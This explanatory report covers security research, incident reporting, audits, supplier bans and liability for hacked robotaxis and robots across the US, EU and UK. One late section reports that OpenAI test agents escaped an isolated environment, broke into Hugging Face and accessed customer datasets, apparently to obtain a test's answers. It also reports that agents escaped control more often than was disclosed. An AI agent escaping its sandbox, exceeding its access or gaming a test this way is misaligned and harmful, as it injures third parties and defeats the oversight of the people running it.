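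Researchers who choose their own targets avoid the problem of companies selecting what gets tested. Sam Curry's group looked for the weakest way into Subaru's systems and found a website that the company presumably hadn't meant to have tested. This kind of work depends on the law. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. A copyright exemption also lets researchers bypass the software locks on a car they lawfully possess.

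The Justice Department's policy does not stop a company from suing researchers, and the copyright exemption does not permit anyone to enter a company's servers. Researchers therefore face much less legal risk when they take apart their own cars than when they test the backend that controls a million others, although a flaw in the backend could do more harm. A company can close this gap in legal protection by promising not to sue people who follow the rules of its bounty programme. The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic shows the limits of such a promise, since the two disagreed about whether Cathedral had followed the rules.

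Companies can fairly object to giving outsiders unlimited permission to test their systems. A stranger testing the servers of a working robotaxi fleet could stop cars by accident, and the company cannot tell a careful researcher from a criminal until afterwards. A copy of the backend, connected to test vehicles on a closed site, would let outsiders try serious attacks without endangering anyone. The copy would be expensive, and the results would apply to the real fleet only if an independent party confirmed that the two systems were the same.

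### Does a company have to report a break-in?

Reports to an authority can reveal failures that tests have missed. The main US reporting rule for self-driving cars is NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which applies to the manufacturers and operators it names. They have five days to report a crash if an automated driving system was active in the 30 seconds before it and someone died, went to hospital or was hit while walking or cycling. The same deadline applies if an airbag opened or a vehicle needed towing. Most less serious crashes go into a monthly report. A company that fails to report truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a total of about $139 million.

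This order defines a crash as requiring a physical impact, so it does not require a report if a hacker stops a hundred robotaxis and nobody runs into them. If another driver hits one of the stopped cars, as happened in Wuhan, the operator probably does have to report it, because the definition includes crashes to which the car contributed by braking. The company can also ask NHTSA to keep its written description of the crash confidential, which is where it would most naturally mention a hacker.

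Some people asked NHTSA to widen the order, but in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) the regulator declined to require reports of near misses, partly because of the extra work for companies. It estimates that reporting now takes 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time jobs across the whole industry, which seems small for companies with thousands of cars on the road. NHTSA's better argument is that, in its experience, minor incidents seldom lead to useful investigations, but this experience comes from crashes. A failed attempt to tamper with a fleet's software could be very useful to know about even though it damaged nothing. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program* criticises the order for no longer requiring reports of some crashes in which a car with a driver-assistance system had to be towed.

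Manufacturers must also report safety defects to NHTSA. A flaw that lets a stranger disable the brakes would presumably count, as the Jeep recall suggests, but the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it does. Other US laws may apply if intruders steal personal data or if the incident matters to investors. A robotaxi company that finds an intruder in its servers does not have to disclose it under these rules if none of these conditions is met.

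The EU goes further. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of products with digital elements to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that somebody is exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has affected a product's security, even if there was no crash or injury. A fuller report is due within 72 hours, and the maker must also inform affected users. However, the NIS Cooperation Group points out that the act excludes vehicles because UN Regulation 155 already covers them, though the act applies to some components sold separately.

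| Event | US crash order | UN Regulation 155, which the US does not apply | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacked robotaxi hits a cyclist | Report within five days | Yearly report, or sooner | Does not apply to vehicles |
| A hacker halts 100 robotaxis without a collision | No report | Yearly report, or sooner | Does not apply to vehicles |
| A criminal exploits a flaw in a household robot | No report | Does not apply to robots | Warning within 24 hours |

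So a household robot is now subject to a faster reporting rule than a robotaxi. Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, partly compensates for this gap because it covers vehicle manufacturers and requires companies to report significant incidents. But all these reports go to authorities, and passengers may never hear of them.

The 24-hour rule also has a gap, because the 24 hours start only when the maker learns that somebody is exploiting a flaw. The researchers who warned Unitree about its robots did not report any attacks, so a warning like theirs would not be enough to trigger the rule. A low number of reports is reassuring only if somebody has checked that the maker's monitoring works.

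### Audits of AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets separate reporting rules for large developers of the most powerful AI models. They must publish a safety framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers.

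The definition of such an incident leaves a gap like the one in the crash order. Copying or altering the weights counts under this part of the law only if it results in death or injury. Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic's business systems would not count, since the agents did not reach any weights and nobody was hurt. The law also focuses on catastrophes, so it is poorly suited to ordinary prompt injection, such as an email that makes an assistant leak a company's files.

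An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there are no results to judge yet.

An auditor can confidentially review access logs and records of past break-ins, but how strongly a pass supports a security claim depends on what the auditor checks. If auditors only compare a developer's conduct with its own framework, a developer with a modest framework can pass easily. A pass would be much stronger evidence if auditors are allowed to hire people to attempt a break-in and then compare the attempt with what the developer's monitoring recorded. Auditors who depend on the developer for next year's contract would also have a reason to be lenient, which is a familiar problem in financial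 auditing.

### Exclusion by country of origin

Some governments now ban certain products instead of trying to verify them. A US Commerce Department rule from January 2025 prohibits the sale of passenger vehicles whose connectivity or automated driving software comes from companies with close ties to China or Russia. The software ban begins with model year 2027, and a ban on connectivity hardware follows with model year 2030. Manufacturers under Chinese or Russian control may not sell connected cars in the US, even if they build them there. Insurance Journal's *EU Needs Smart-Car Data Security Rules And Can Learn From China* (2026) describes the effect as a ban on personal smart cars from China and Russia.

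The EU judges suppliers by common criteria instead of naming countries. The NIS Cooperation Group is most concerned about driving software, communication systems and vehicle controls that can receive remote updates. Its criteria point to suppliers that have military links or come from countries whose intelligence laws can force them to hand over data. The European Commission presents the toolbox for this work as a companion to the Cybersecurity Act revision it proposed in January 2026. The toolbox is not binding, as Osborne Clarke notes, so each member state decides how far to go.

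The argument for excluding a supplier starts from the claim that every other check is weak. No inspector can prove that a car's software contains no hidden command, or that the next update won't add one. A government can at least assess whether another state has the power and a motive to coerce the supplier, and exclusion works even if nobody finds the backdoor. China applies similar reasoning when it requires carmakers to obtain a data security certificate and periodically bars Teslas from sensitive areas.

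Critics can reply that this is trade policy presented as security policy. The bans do not depend on any flaw in the product, and they protect domestic carmakers from strong competitors. Chinese companies built nearly one in ten of the passenger cars sold in Europe in December 2025, and the US had already imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. The NIS Cooperation Group also wants rules on where companies may store sensitive data to be "based on reciprocity", a term used in trade negotiations, even though how another country treats European companies does not determine whether data is at risk.

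Both descriptions can be true of the same rule, and its details help to show which motive is stronger. The US rule leaves out parts such as seats and tyres, which suits a security purpose. But it also exempts most open-source software, although the EU ranks a backdoor in a widely used open-source library among its top risks. The ban on Chinese-controlled manufacturers, even those that use American software, is harder to classify. It makes sense if a government could coerce the manufacturer, but a competitor would also ask for it.

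The US ban on some manufacturers shows little about whether the cars still on sale are secure. Researchers have broken into a Jeep, a Tesla, a Kia and a Subaru, all from manufacturers that the ban still allows.

Insurance Journal reports that the Centre for Eastern Studies, a Warsaw think tank, prefers an additional security certificate, with particular scrutiny of manufacturers from outside the EU. This would preserve more competition than a ban, but a coerced manufacturer could mislead these inspectors too. A stricter version would have an independent European company hold the signing keys and approve every update. This would stop the manufacturer from sending hidden commands to the fleet in an update, though it could still have built something into the car before delivery.

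## Who is liable when a hacked system causes harm?

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which a hacker used a driverless car to injure someone, but an invented case can show how the law would probably work. A researcher reports a flaw in a robotaxi's driving software on 1 March. The software supplier finishes a patch on 1 June, the vehicle maker passes it on to the operator on 1 July, and the operator plans to install it on 1 August. On 20 July, an unknown attacker uses the flaw to make one of the cars hit a pedestrian, whose medical bills and lost income total $2 million.

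The attacker is plainly liable, but an injured pedestrian can't collect money from someone nobody can identify. Even if the police find the attacker, he or she may live abroad or have no money. That leaves the operator, the vehicle maker, the software supplier and their insurers, each of which can point out that somebody else committed the crime.

### United States: was the attack foreseeable?

Existing US law can handle most claims over harm from hacked self-driving cars, according to *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles*, a study for the research institute RAND (Winkelman, Buenaventura and colleagues, 2019). An injured pedestrian could argue that a company failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or that the product was defective (product liability). Either way, a court would weigh how foreseeable the attack was against the cost of a less vulnerable design.

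The American judge Learned Hand expressed this kind of weighing as a formula in 1947. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution although

*B* < *pL*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *p* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the harm. Suppose the operator could have installed the patch a month sooner for $200,000, and the chance of an attack in that month was 1%. If an attacker could injure only one pedestrian, *pL* is $20,000 and waiting was reasonable. If the flaw let an attacker injure a hundred people at once, *pL* is $2 million and waiting was negligent, even though this attacker used only one car. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, and *p* is especially hard to estimate for hacking.

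Foreseeability also matters because a company may not be liable for a stranger's crime that it had no reason to expect. Winkelman and colleagues think that much will depend on whether the company knew of earlier attacks through the same flaw. The first victim of a new kind of attack would therefore have the weakest claim. The researcher's report of 1 March would help the pedestrian, although it was a warning and not an attack. A company that discourages researchers from reporting flaws might even do better in court than one that invites reports, unless the court asks what the company should have known.

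The pedestrian would probably sue all three companies and leave them to argue over how much of the liability each should bear. The supplier took three months to write the patch, the maker held it for another month, and the operator had had it for 19 days at the time of the attack. According to RAND's analysis, an owner who rejects an important security update can be liable. A similar argument could be made against an operator that postpones one.

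If the attacker had tampered with the traffic lights instead of the car, the pedestrian might have to sue a public agency. Many agencies have legal immunity, though it varies by state and may not cover neglect of routine work such as road maintenance.

RAND's optimistic forecast applies to small and medium-sized attacks. It is based on invented scenarios, such as one in which a hacker steers an officer's car into a military jet.

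### Owners of a hackable car that nobody attacked

Most people who buy a hackable car never suffer an attack, and US federal courts have given them little relief. After researchers took control of a Jeep in 2015, four owners sued Fiat Chrysler and Harman, which had designed the entertainment system, arguing that they had overpaid for cars with a hidden security flaw. In 2018, a judge let them represent buyers in Illinois, Michigan and Missouri, a group of about 220,000 drivers, according to Faegre Drinker's *Theoretical Injury Won't Hack It*.

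Judge Staci Yandle, who took over the case, dismissed it in 2020 for lack of standing. A federal court can hear a claim only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. In her order for the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Illinois, *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al* (2020), Yandle noted that the only known hack among 1.2 million cars was carried out by two highly trained researchers in a controlled setting. The owners' own expert thought the car should have had secure gateways and six CAN bus segments instead of two, but conceded that a vulnerability does not by itself make a product defective. Yandle also saw no sign that the cars had lost market value.

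An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022 on narrower grounds. According to Justia's *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), owners can rely on allegations at the start of a lawsuit but must show evidence of their loss once both sides have gathered evidence. The Jeep owners had reports from two experts. One had surveyed consumers about the car features they would choose, and the other had used the answers to calculate a loss per vehicle. But the owners turned to these reports "far too late", according to Inside Privacy's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Dismissal of Class Claims Based Upon Speculative Hacking Risk* (2022), so the appeals court did not decide whether such evidence would be enough.

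Later that year, another federal appeals court let parents sue Evenflo over its children's booster seats, although they claimed no physical injury. According to Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Holds Alleged Overpayment Enough for Article III Standing* (2022), the parents said they had overpaid because Evenflo misrepresented its safety testing. The two rulings are compatible because the Evenflo suit was still at the stage where allegations are enough.

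For now, the owner of a hackable car can expect a patch but not compensation. Proving a loss is hard because buyers can't tell a secure car from an insecure one, so there is no price difference to show a court. A prompt recall makes a loss even harder to prove. This is fair to a maker whose patch works, but it also lets a maker sell cars with weak security for years and, if nobody attacks, pay only for the recall. Owners would probably have a better case if the maker made a specific false claim, for instance that the entertainment unit has no connection to the brakes.

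### European Union: a missing update can be a defect

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) is more favorable to the pedestrian, who has to prove the injury, a defect in the product and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older robotaxis remain under a 1985 directive.

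Software counts as a product, even when it runs on a company's servers. The pedestrian can therefore claim the full amount from either the vehicle maker or the software supplier. Volunteers who write free software outside a business are exempt, but a vehicle maker that builds their code into its cars is liable for the flaws in it.

Under the directive, a vulnerability makes a car defective if it leaves the car less safe than the public is entitled to expect. A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses this defence if the defect is the lack of a security update that it could have supplied, even though the directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates.

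Only the victim's own fault can reduce what the companies owe, so neither the attacker's crime nor the operator's delay lowers the amount. If the pedestrian had owned the car and negligently failed to install the patch, the companies might owe less.

A maker is also exempt if nobody could have discovered the flaw with the most advanced knowledge available, though member states may abolish this defence. Avoiding researchers does not help a maker qualify, because the test is what anyone could have known, not what the maker itself knew. In the invented case, the defence would probably fail because a researcher had found the flaw while the maker could still update the car.

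The directive also accounts for companies having more information than victims. Once the pedestrian has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the car was defective. It can make the same presumption if a defect is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

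The directive's list of liable companies does not include an operator that only runs the cars, so a claim against it depends on national law. But an operator that develops the driving software or puts its own brand on the car counts as a manufacturer.

The directive offers much less to victims of a mass halt. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost private data, but not purely financial losses, so a shopkeeper who lost sales because robotaxis blocked the street would get nothing under it. However, a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective under the directive. If a car stopped in a fast lane for that reason and another driver hit it, anyone injured could have a claim.

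### United Kingdom: the insurer pays first

British compensation for road accidents relies on a negligent driver with compulsory insurance, but a self-driving car has no driver to blame, as Morgan points out in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* therefore makes the insurer pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, so an injured pedestrian does not have to work out which company was at fault. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the vehicle maker.

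The policy can exclude cases where someone it covers has made prohibited changes to the software or has failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. These exclusions affect only claims by insured people, so the insurer still has to pay an injured pedestrian, but it may recover the money from the operator if the policy allows it.

The Act defines an update as safety-critical if using the vehicle without it would be unsafe. Mills & Reeve's *Self driving cars and safety critical software updates* criticised this definition as circular when the Act was still a bill. An operator that received an update without a warning label could argue that it could not have known how urgent the update was.

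The wording causes a bigger problem if the attacker steers the car remotely. A vehicle is "driving itself" only if no individual is controlling it, so an insurer could argue that the rule does not apply. If the attacker instead planted software that caused the crash without further commands, the pedestrian would have a stronger claim. It would be odd for compensation to depend on this difference, which the pedestrian could neither see nor influence, but no court seems to have settled the point.

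Supposing that the car did count as driving itself, the outcome in the three places depends on the date of the attack in different ways:

| When the attack happens | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone reports the flaw | Weak claim, unless similar attacks were known | Maker and supplier liable if the car was defective, unless nobody could have found the flaw | Insurer pays |
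| After the report, before the patch | Stronger claim against the supplier, which knew | Maker and supplier liable if the car was defective | Insurer pays |
| After the operator receives the patch, before it installs it | Claim against the operator as well | Maker and supplier still liable if the flaw made the car defective when sold | Insurer pays, and may recover from the operator |

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 will require each self-driving vehicle to have an authorised company that is responsible for how it drives. A vehicle with nobody in charge on board will also need a licensed operator. The Act makes it a crime to give the authorities false safety information or withhold safety information from them. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* describes the Act as building on the insurer's role, with detailed rules to come later. In June 2025, the government set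 a target of bringing the whole system into force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

### When the AI does the hacking

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment meant to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

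California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

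OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI has since made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including stronger safeguards and published reports. Common practice in an industry can be evidence of what care is reasonable, but a whole industry can also be careless. His reply does not explain the gap between 27 and 80, which could be due to concealment or to different definitions of an incident.

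The robotaxi companies could blame an outside criminal, but OpenAI was running these agents itself, and nobody has reported that a person told them to attack Hugging Face. The dispute is therefore about whether OpenAI should have foreseen what its agents would do.

California's suit relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, but no damages for Hugging Face. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, and the court orders would matter much more. The penalties would be far higher if the court counted every customer reached by a false statement.

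### Can liability stand in for verification?

Outsiders can rarely check whether a system is secure, but they can make its vendor pay when it fails. In theory, this works without any inspection, because a company that expects to pay for all the harm from an attack has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The company also knows its own systems better than a regulator does.

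Lawsuits can also reveal facts. The EU's disclosure rule gives victims access to evidence that companies would otherwise withhold, and California's investigation produced the figure of 80 incidents. But this way of getting information is slow and incomplete. The Jeep case lasted seven years, and the California Attorney General complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages.

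Liability gives a company too little incentive to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a fleet attack that causes $20 billion of harm, and the operator is worth $5 billion. The expected harm to society is $200 million a year, but the operator can lose only $5 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. A separate braking system that prevented the attack for $100 million a year would save society more than it cost, but the operator would spend more on it than it saved.

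Insurance could close this gap, because an insurer that has to pay for attacks has a reason to inspect the operator's security and charge more if it is poor. But insurers rely on accidents happening independently. If 1,000 cars each have a 1% chance of a claim in a year, the insurer can expect about ten claims and will almost never face more than 20. A single hack could produce all 1,000 claims in one evening, as many as the insurer would expect in a hundred years.

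Insurers exclude some attacks from their policies. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers sell cover, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude at least state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The attack on one pedestrian would not meet that description, but a state-backed attack on fleets across a country might. An insurer that has excluded an attack has no financial reason to check whether the operator could withstand it.

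The UK's rule prevents insurers from using such exclusions against an injured pedestrian, so insurers still have a reason to check. The rule does limit payments for property damage in any one accident, and the 2018 Act counts causally related accidents as one. An insurer might therefore argue that a hundred crashes from a single hack share one limit. Payments for injuries have no such limit, so a large attack could still ruin the insurer.

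Winkelman and colleagues warn that a large attack could bankrupt companies, exceed what insurers and reinsurers (which insure the insurers) can cover, and leave victims without compensation. They suggest that governments consider acting as reinsurer of last resort, as the United States did for terrorism after September 11, 2001. The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent companies. A public guarantee would help victims but give companies less reason to prevent an attack, since taxpayers would bear the largest losses. A government could make security tests by outsiders a condition of the guarantee, but it would then depend on the kind of verification that liability was supposed to replace.
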